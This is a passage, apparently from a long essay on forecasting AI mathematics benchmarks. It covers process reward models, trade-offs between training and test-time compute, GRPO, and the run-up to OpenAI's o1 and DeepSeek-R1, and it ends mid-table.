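Either reward model removed about a third of the wrong answers, and the one trained on process labels did hardly better than the one trained on outcome labels. The figures for faulty steps are too noisy to separate the two. The team explained the similarity by suggesting that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps, perhaps because that is easier than working out the answer. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The team cautioned that this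 might hold only in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

For someone forecasting MATH, the bottom two rows of the table were more informative than the comparison itself. The training method there is the self-taught reasoning of Zelikman and colleagues, which had left GPT-J with 89.3% wrong answers on GSM8K. With a better base model and voting, the error fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.5% for the same model and voting without the training. The method's poor early result on mathematics was therefore largely due to the small model. The evidence about MATH was discouraging. On its easiest subject, pre-algebra, the DeepMind models failed on 60% to 70% of the problems the team tried, whatever feedback the models had received. Minerva, which was much larger and had been trained on far more mathematics, failed on 29% of pre-algebra problems.

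### Labelling 800,000 steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested process reward models on MATH. They took the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, and trained it on a further 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. They had it write solutions to training problems, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned it on them once so that it would put each step on its own line. This model, the generator, wrote all the solutions in the main experiment.

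Human labellers then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. For nearly all the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels simpler. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that there are no errors, and for an incorrect one the process label adds only the location of the first error.

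A reward model learns little from solutions with obvious errors, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. They retrained the reward model repeatedly as labels came in. In a smaller experiment, this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The final training set had about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions, about 80 times as many steps as Uesato and colleagues had.

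To compare whole solutions, the team needed a single score for each. If the process reward model gives the steps of a solution probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of being correct, the solution's score is the product

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Because a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, one doubtful step can lower it sharply. A four-step solution with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99 scores 0.39, while one with 0.95 at every step scores 0.81. The product also penalises length. Ten steps at 0.95 score 0.60, below the 0.66 for four steps at 0.90. Using the lowest step probability as the score would reverse that ranking. In practice the choice made little difference. The best result was 78.2% with the product and 77.8% with the lowest probability. An outcome reward model doesn't need such a rule, because its prediction at the last token is the score.

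The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The team also tried questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions that were published after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and generated 100 solutions to each.

| Choice among solutions | MATH, 1,860 solutions | Recent exams, 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
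| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the process reward model solved 43 more of the 500 problems than voting did and 29 more than the outcome reward model. Its advantage grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem. The generator solved one trigonometry problem on only 0.1% of attempts, so 1,860 attempts would contain about two correct solutions. The process reward model ranked a correct one first.

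The two reward models had trained on different data, the outcome model on about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, and the process model mostly on deceptive wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers, and process labels gave better results at every dataset size. They also explained why DeepMind had found so little difference. In their experiments, a small amount of process feedback did about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and process feedback did better only when there was much more of it. They thought process feedback had the advantage because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking an attempt wrong conveys little.

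Process reward models have had a mixed record since then. *PROCESSBENCH*, a test of whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, showed that they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that they had not worked for it. Researchers have since found cheaper sources of step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists automated labelling and formal verification tools, but objects that a process reward model is still a learned judge that a system can learn to fool. Models also still reach right answers by bad reasoning, the fault that step labels were meant to fix. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), leading models attempted 32 problems chosen because a weaker model had reached the right answers only by bad reasoning. Between 14% and 48% of the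 leading models' right answers also rested on bad reasoning.

### Right numbers, partly right reasons

Steinhardt resolved the MATH question at 69.6%, the majority-vote result, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He excluded the higher score of 78.2% because the reward model's training data included 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 original test problems. The team had added them to avoid overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, and had tested only on the remaining 500. The MMLU result was 86.4%, which GPT-4 reached when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and this was at his 66th percentile. Both results were well inside his range. The MATH result would still have been inside it if he had counted the 78.2%, which was at roughly his 64th percentile.

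His reasons can be checked against his own later estimate of where the gain on MATH came from.

| Source of gain | Points expected in July 2022 | Points estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts | 8, at most 25 | None that counted |
| Enough text for the model's size | About 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More text in general training | Not considered | 2 |
| Technical text | About 5 | −1 |
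| Written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |

The right-hand column adds up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. The column is mostly guesswork because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, but it does show two mistakes that Steinhardt acknowledged. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and he had assumed that each ingredient could only improve, but Lightman and colleagues used far less mathematical text than Google had.

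The 8 points for written-out reasoning are the most doubtful. Steinhardt attributed them to the step in which the generator trained on its own correct solutions, essentially one round of self-taught reasoning. Huang and colleagues had used a similar technique to raise a GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues, however, meant the step only to teach a format. Lewkowycz and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on MATH improved PaLM but not Minerva, which suggests that such training adds less to a model already trained on a lot of good mathematics. If Steinhardt was right, the largest part of the gain came from a method published in March 2022 that he had not listed, as he had been thinking about better prompting.

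His worst judgement was about verifiers. Using Minerva's tables, he had estimated that better selection could add 8 points, the largest gain available, but he doubted that anyone would soon build a verifier for MATH, the best-known way to get it. Ten months later, Lightman and colleagues built one and gained 8.6 points over voting, which Steinhardt's evaluation rounds to about 10. Calculators also arrived soon after the deadline. In August 2023, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, though people disputed whether such a score should count.

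Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill, and the success of both depended on GPT-4, which produced the MMLU score and was the base model for the MATH score. No public paper described GPT-4 in July 2022. One forecaster later wrote that they had not forecast on the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Steinhardt learned from his reading what a better model could achieve, and inferred from his count of papers that there was a reasonable chance one would appear.

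### Metaculus and Hypermind

Hypermind ran a new round of forecasts that closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his. The table gives the Hypermind and Metaculus medians from mid-July, along with Steinhardt's trend extensions.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
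| Trend at its old pace | 85.1% | 89% |
| Trend slowed by judgement | 71% | 85% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself because its users expected a little more progress, which helped on MMLU. This optimism hurt on MATH, where the result fell below the lower quartile of the distribution that Metaculus displays beside it. That distribution has a lower quartile of 70.7% and a median of 76.3%. Steinhardt's first median of 71% was also closer to the result than the 73% he settled on after looking at Metaculus.

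Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their narrower distribution contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Steinhardt had said in July that their MMLU median looked too low, because combining two published models would already give 74.2%. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% in October, two months after the round closed. One participant suspected that the current scores Hypermind displayed had anchored less informed entrants to low numbers.

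Extending a straight line could also have avoided that mistake. A line from GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022 rises by about 1.2 points a month and reaches 85% at the end of June 2023, closer to the result than Steinhardt's median. By that line, GPT-4's score was not a trend break. But the line is easy to choose in hindsight, and one drawn from the previous record, 60.0% in December 2021, through Chinchilla's score would have reached 98% by the same date. On MATH, where the record consisted of a low score and a jump, extending the line overshot by 15 points, and Steinhardt's detailed look at Minerva gave him a reason to expect a smaller gain.

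## July 2023 to September 2024: research on longer reasoning before OpenAI's o1

Verifiers and majority voting had both raised scores on MATH by using more computation on each question. This is called test-time compute, as distinct from the compute used to train the model. In the fourteen months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, several groups tried to measure how far test-time compute could substitute for training compute, and when it no longer could.

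### Exchanging training compute for test-time compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the earliest clean measurement of the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play it with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. An AlphaZero player searches through possible continuations before each move, and a larger search takes more compute. Jones trained every network with searches of 64 positions, then had networks play with searches of between 1 and 512. Players improved with more training and with larger searches. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player cut its test-time compute about fifteenfold and still play as well, until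 there was no search left to cut.

Jones had expected to need much less test-time compute than that, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. He also suspected that some of the regularity might be specific to Hex, so the result was weak evidence about language models.

On 28 July 2023 Epoch AI published a survey, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). Villalobos and Atkinson collected data on five techniques, including search in Hex and drawing many solutions from a language model. They also estimated the exchange rates between training and inference compute for models like GPT-4.

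| Kind of task | Increase in test-time compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks, such as programs and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

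A worked conversion shows why this matters for benchmarks. For AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, Villalobos and Atkinson found that a tenfold saving in training compute cost about 10^1.5, or 32, times as much test-time compute. Let *T* be the training compute of a large model and *I* the compute it needs to produce one token. Producing *n* tokens costs *T* + *nI* in total. A model with a tenth of the training compute costs *T*/10 + 32*nI* for the same quality of work. The totals are equal when

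0.9*T* = 31*nI*, or *n* ≈ 0.029 × *T*/*I*.

For GPT-3, *T*/*I* is about 10^12, so the break-even point is about 29 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a solution, MATH's 5,000 test problems take 5 million tokens, so the smaller model with extra attempts reaches the score with far less total compute. The larger model uses far less compute for a service whose 300 million users each draw 1,000 tokens a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. The calculation mixes figures from two systems, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

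Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that companies would sell models that used little test-time compute, but could get much better performance from the same models on a small scale by using more. A frontier score needs only one expensive run, so benchmark scores could be well above what products achieved. The two thought that on some tasks, GPT-4 with enough test-time compute might match a model trained with 100 times as much compute, roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

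A later check came out close to their estimate. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The larger model needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. (MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which does not match its token counts.)

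Villalobos and Atkinson's survey could not quantify the effect of chain of thought, because in their data a model either wrote out its reasoning or didn't. The survey therefore did not show what would happen if a model reasoned for ten or a hundred times as long.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) expressed the benefits of individual methods in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a method raises the score of a model trained with compute *C* from *p* to *p\**, and the model would have needed training compute *C′* to reach *p\** without the method, the gain is *C′*/*C*. Davidson and colleagues could usually establish only a lower bound, by finding a small model with the method that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as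 a calculator, outscored GPT-3 on mathematics although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Test-time cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | About 8 more on a mathematics benchmark | No increase |
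| Technical training data and majority voting | More than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | More than 64 |

Most of the methods they studied gained more than a factor of 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They predicted that researchers would keep finding and combining such methods.

This was encouraging but hard to turn into a predicted score. The methods in the table had been published by mid-2023 and had already contributed to record scores, so adding their gains to the best current scores would have counted them twice. Davidson and colleagues had run no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and didn't know how the gains would combine. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the gains from methods that work in the same way to overlap, and thought combinations would save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training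 compute unless answers could be checked with little compute.

### Many attempts, and the trouble of choosing one

In July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions to each problem from openly available models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. (The figures here come from a revision of December 2024.) If a model solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt, its expected coverage after *k* attempts is the average over all problems of

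1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*.

In an invented test with three problems, a model solves one on 10% of its attempts, another on 1% and the third on 0.1%. The table gives the chance that it has solved each problem at least once.

| Attempts | 10% problem | 1% problem | 0.1% problem | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

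Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 20 to 35 points, because the model can then solve the next hardest problem. Brown and colleagues found this kind of steady rise, on a logarithmic scale of attempts, across mathematics and programming tasks. For most models and tasks, coverage closely followed the curve *c* = exp(*ak*^*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are estimated from the data. The fit was poor on a set of formal proofs.

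Selecting a correct attempt was harder than generating one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of 128 MATH problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

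Voting misses rare right answers, but a verifier could in principle find them. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. The off-the-shelf reward model wasn't good enough to pick such solutions out.

The coverage figures for MATH probably overstate the models' ability, though. Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, and it seems unlikely to have reached most of those answers by reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning only on the easier benchmark and with a much better model.

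A computer can check programs and formal proofs, which makes it easier to pick a correct one from many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with single-file fixes, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system had solved 43%. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which ordinary entrants could not use, so the 56% score assumes perfect selection among the attempts. The cost saving was easier to achieve. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of problems for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 24.0% for $39.

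A week or so later, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of test-time compute on MATH. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2. One of their methods, beam search, uses a process reward model while the solution is still in progress:

1. Draw *N* candidates for the first step of the solution.
2. Score each candidate with the process reward model.
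3. Keep the best-scoring *N*/*M* and discard the rest.
4. Draw *M* continuations of each survivor, then score and discard again until the solutions are complete.

With a small compute budget, beam search beat sampling complete solutions and choosing among them. With a large budget it often did worse, because more searching also finds more solutions that the reward model overrates. Some of these overrated solutions repeated uninformative steps at the end, and others were only one or two steps long. More beam search lowered the score on the easier questions, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

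In their other method, Snell and colleagues had the model revise its own answers. Prompting alone did not work, so they fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy then rose with each revision, even past the fourth. But the model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its answers.

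"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" showed that choosing the method according to each question's difficulty could match the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to four times less compute. That figure excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per question.

They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*PD* operations, and producing *d* tokens takes about 2*Pd*. A model *M* times as large costs *M* times as much on both counts. If the small model gets the same total budget and spends the difference on answering, it can multiply its test-time compute by

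*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × *D*/*d*.

With *M* = 14, the result depends heavily on how much the model will have to write over its lifetime.

| Tokens produced per training token (*d*/*D*) | Multiple of test-time compute the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Extra test-time compute generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions when the model had little text to generate. The larger model usually did better on hard questions or when there was a lot of text to generate. Snell and colleagues thought their results pointed to a future in which developers use less compute for training and more for answering. A follow-up published after o1, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen test-time method could beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, though the best method depended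 heavily on the model, the reward model and the question's difficulty.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Other work focused on improving the reasoning itself. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, December 2023) trained process reward models without human labellers. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight completions succeed from the second step and only one of eight from the third, the third step probably contains a mistake. Snell and colleagues used this method for their reward model. They first tried the step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, but found that a reward model trained on them was easy to exploit, perhaps because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions rather than PaLM 2's.

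DeepSeek took the method further. In February 2024, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages, fine-tuned it on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model about as large as the first to estimate how good an answer to expect on each question. Shao and colleagues replaced that model with an average. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of *G* answers to the same question, gives each a reward *rᵢ*, and computes an advantage for each:

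*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on how far each update can shift any token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep the process stable.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets a question right on two of eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Self-taught reasoning without hints also learns nothing in that case. When some attempts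 are right, GRPO also uses the wrong answers, which self-taught reasoning discards.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek rewarded each solution with a score from a reward model, not directly for matching the known answer. They trained the reward model as *Math-Shepherd* had, using labels derived from known answers. They took questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 solutions to each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution.

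| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After training on mathematical text | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |
| With a majority vote among 64 solutions | Not reported | 60.9% |

Minerva, with 77 times as many parameters, had scored 33.6% on MATH without voting, so the result in the first row was already impressive. Reinforcement learning, the step that mattered most for what came later, added 4.9 points, about half as much as either the worked solutions or the vote. It also improved the model on Chinese mathematics tests that were not in the reinforcement-learning data, which suggests the model had learned more than the style of two benchmarks. But the cap of 1,024 tokens ruled out very long reasoning, and readers could not tell from the paper what the algorithm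 would do for a much larger model without that cap.

Two extensions of self-taught reasoning appeared in early 2024. *V-STaR* (Hosseini and colleagues, February 2024) trained a verifier on wrong solutions as well as right ones, then used it to choose among attempts at test time. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, March 2024) removed the need for questions and answers. The model writes short pieces of hidden reasoning as it reads ordinary text, and training favours the pieces that help it predict what comes next. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 5.9% to 10.9% with no training on the benchmark. The idea was striking, but a forecaster could easily have ignored the score, as with the original method in 2022.

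### Reasons to doubt a jump

Long reasoning helps only if a model can notice its own mistakes, and three papers from late 2023 found that models could not do this unaided. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Some earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

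In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two connected points may share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking a colouring than at producing one. When an outside program checked the answers, repeated attempts raised its score, but the content of the feedback made almost no difference. The gain came from having several tries and a program that could recognise a correct answer. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati found something similar with planning problems, where GPT-4 approved many of its own invalid plans.

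In these experiments, as in those of Brown and colleagues, models often produced a right answer and then failed to recognise it. All three papers tested models without further training and changed only the prompt. By August 2024, Snell and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning could teach a model to revise its answers with some success. They expected later models to revise better, partly because developers would deliberately train for it. A forecaster had to decide whether the failures were a limit of language models or reflected a skill that nobody had yet taught them on a large scale. The published evidence only weakly supported the second explanation, because the fine-tuned model still changed over a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

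The other reason for doubt was that language models seemed to have stopped improving much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argued in April 2024 that they were reaching diminishing returns, as several laboratories had caught up with GPT-4 and none had far surpassed it. Benchmark scores gave his argument some support. In the comparison that Shao and colleagues published in February 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% on MATH with a single attempt and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. On MMLU, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI later reported a score of 88.0% for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024.

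Neither comparison was strong evidence of a plateau. Hendrycks and colleagues had put expert performance on MMLU at about 90%, so models had little room left to improve on it. The best score on MATH had kept rising through methods that made more use of the model, while people who saw a plateau were mostly looking at what a model could do in a single attempt. GPT-4 with code execution reached 84.3% in August 2023, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics reached 91.1% in May 2024 by choosing among 256 attempts.

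### Who expected a jump

The researchers who measured test-time compute expected it to matter more, but none of them gave a date or a score. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, made the boldest public prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that models like GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes' thought, and that teaching them to use millions would be like giving them months. He cited Jones's work on Hex as part of his evidence and estimated that 10,000 times as much test-time compute might be worth about 1,000 times as much training compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also expected models to solve GPQA within the next generation or two. At the time, the best model scored about 60% on it and specialists about 80%.

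The argument's obvious weakness was its extrapolation. Jones had varied the size of the search by a factor of 512 in a board game, and Aschenbrenner applied the resulting exchange rate to a factor of 10,000 in language. At Jones's rate, the larger factor would be equivalent to about 2,500 times the training compute, so Aschenbrenner's round number was conservative. The main uncertainty was whether the rate applied to language at all. Aschenbrenner said he had relied on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. Because he had recently worked at OpenAI, readers could not tell how much of his argument he could have made from the published papers alone.

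Meanwhile, news outlets were reporting leaks. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a project called Q\*, which could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. This report alone was of little use to a forecaster, because GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on GSM8K and Reuters did not explain what was new about the method.

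A second, more specific Reuters report in July 2024 described a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly Q\*, and quoted a source who compared its approach to self-taught reasoning. Another source said that OpenAI had internally tested a system that scored over 90% on MATH, although Reuters could not establish that the system was Strawberry. *o1* (Thompson, 2024), a profile published the month the model was released, lists Strawberry as the model's internal project name.

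The July 2024 report gave readers who trusted it two months' notice that a system was coming and a good idea of which published paper was relevant. But the information came from anonymous sources, so a forecaster who used it was relying on news rather than published research. The papers alone gave little reason to pick self-taught reasoning from a dozen methods, some of which had much better published scores.

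### The announcement

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It published no details of the algorithm. The table compares o1 and an earlier version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o. AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students.

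| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote among 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest where GPT-4o had the most room to improve. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem, while the Google model that scored 91.1% in May had used 256. OpenAI noted that MATH no longer separated the best models and turned to AIME instead. o1 scored 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its attempts, 19 points more than with a single attempt, so choosing among many solutions still helped a model that already reasoned at length.

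OpenAI recruited specialists with doctorates to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. The company said o1 was the first model to do this, but that the result did not make it more capable than a person with a doctorate in general.

Within minutes of Floris van Doorn posting *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) on a forum about machine learning for formal proofs, Jason Rute replied that the approach was very reminiscent of what already worked in that field, where systems combine search at test time with reinforcement learning on their own results. OpenAI did not release the full o1 that day, so outsiders could not yet check the scores in the last column.

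## September 2024 to early 2025: how far the earlier papers matched o1 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1, it described the training in general terms as large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning. It did not disclose the rewards, the data, or whether the model searched among alternatives before answering. Researchers who wanted to build something similar had read the same papers as forecasters and had to choose one mechanism. Their choices are a fair test of whether those papers had shown how to build such a model.

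### Guesses from outside

ARC Prize guessed at o1's method in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published the day after OpenAI announced the model. ARC Prize runs a competition on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. It guessed that OpenAI had generated many chains of thought and trained on them, using automatic checks in mathematics and code and human labels in less formal areas such as planning, an approach close to self-taught reasoning. It also speculated that o1 searched or backtracked while answering, with a second model scoring the reasoning. After DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, ARC Prize listed o1 as a system without search, though this was still an outsider's inference.

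Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, went further and built something. They started from the eight examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published, which ran from 510 tokens for a safety question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" were common in the harder ones, and the team took them as signs that the model was reconsidering its steps. They concluded that o1 had learned from whole explorations, including the wrong turns, and they tried to manufacture such explorations from published parts:

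1. Fine-tune DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter base model to write one numbered step per line.
2. For each problem, draw several possible first steps, then several continuations of each, to make a tree. With three continuations at each point and ten steps, the last level alone has 3^10 = 59,049 steps, so a process reward model prunes the bad ones.
3. Trace a path through the tree that takes some wrong branches, notes why they are wrong, backtracks and ends at the right answer.
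4. Have GPT-4o rewrite the path as continuous text, and fine-tune the model on the result.

Trained on only 327 of these texts, the model scored 47.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 38.6% for a version trained on just the correct paths from the same trees. In a second run, with different initial fine-tuning, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. The gain of about 8 points was real progress for so little data, but Shao and colleagues had already reached 51.7% on MATH in February with the same base model and reinforcement learning. (They used the full test set, so the comparison is approximate.) The published process reward model from *Math-Shepherd* struggled to judge steps on difficult problems, so Qin and colleagues replaced it with o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released with o1-preview. Their reproduction therefore depended on a model from the family they were trying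 to reproduce. They acknowledged that they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1 worked.

In November the group tried distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted OpenAI's models to write long solutions, which took some care because o1 hides its reasoning. They then fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on tens of thousands of these solutions. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME exams, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The researchers claim in their subtitle to surpass o1-preview, but a one-problem lead could easily be chance, and the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview is about 13 problems.

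Distillation does not explain how anyone could train the first such model, and Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model is limited by the ability of the model it copies. They still described tree search as one of the most effective ways to produce long reasoning, though it takes a lot of compute. Ten weeks after o1's release, their team, which knew the literature well and was working on the problem full time, had not settled on plain reinforcement learning with checked answers.

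### DeepSeek's recipe

Guo, Yang and colleagues described two reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, and released both for anyone to download. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. They trained it with GRPO, the algorithm from the DeepSeekMath paper, and two rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether a program could confirm the final answer to a mathematics problem, or whether code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers, and neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

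According to a later, longer version of the paper, each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 solutions to each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. A solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long until the team doubled the limit after 8,200 steps. Both the score and the length of the solutions then jumped. Shao and colleagues had stopped each solution at 1,024 tokens and used a model with about a hundredth as many parameters.

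During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 77.9% in the later version of the paper. A majority vote raised it to 86.7%. o1's comparable scores in September were 74.4% and 83.3%. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the reward did not target either change. The 2023 papers that found models failing to correct their own mistakes had therefore tested models that were not trained to do so.

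R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team trained a second model, R1, in four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and an instruction-following test.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% |
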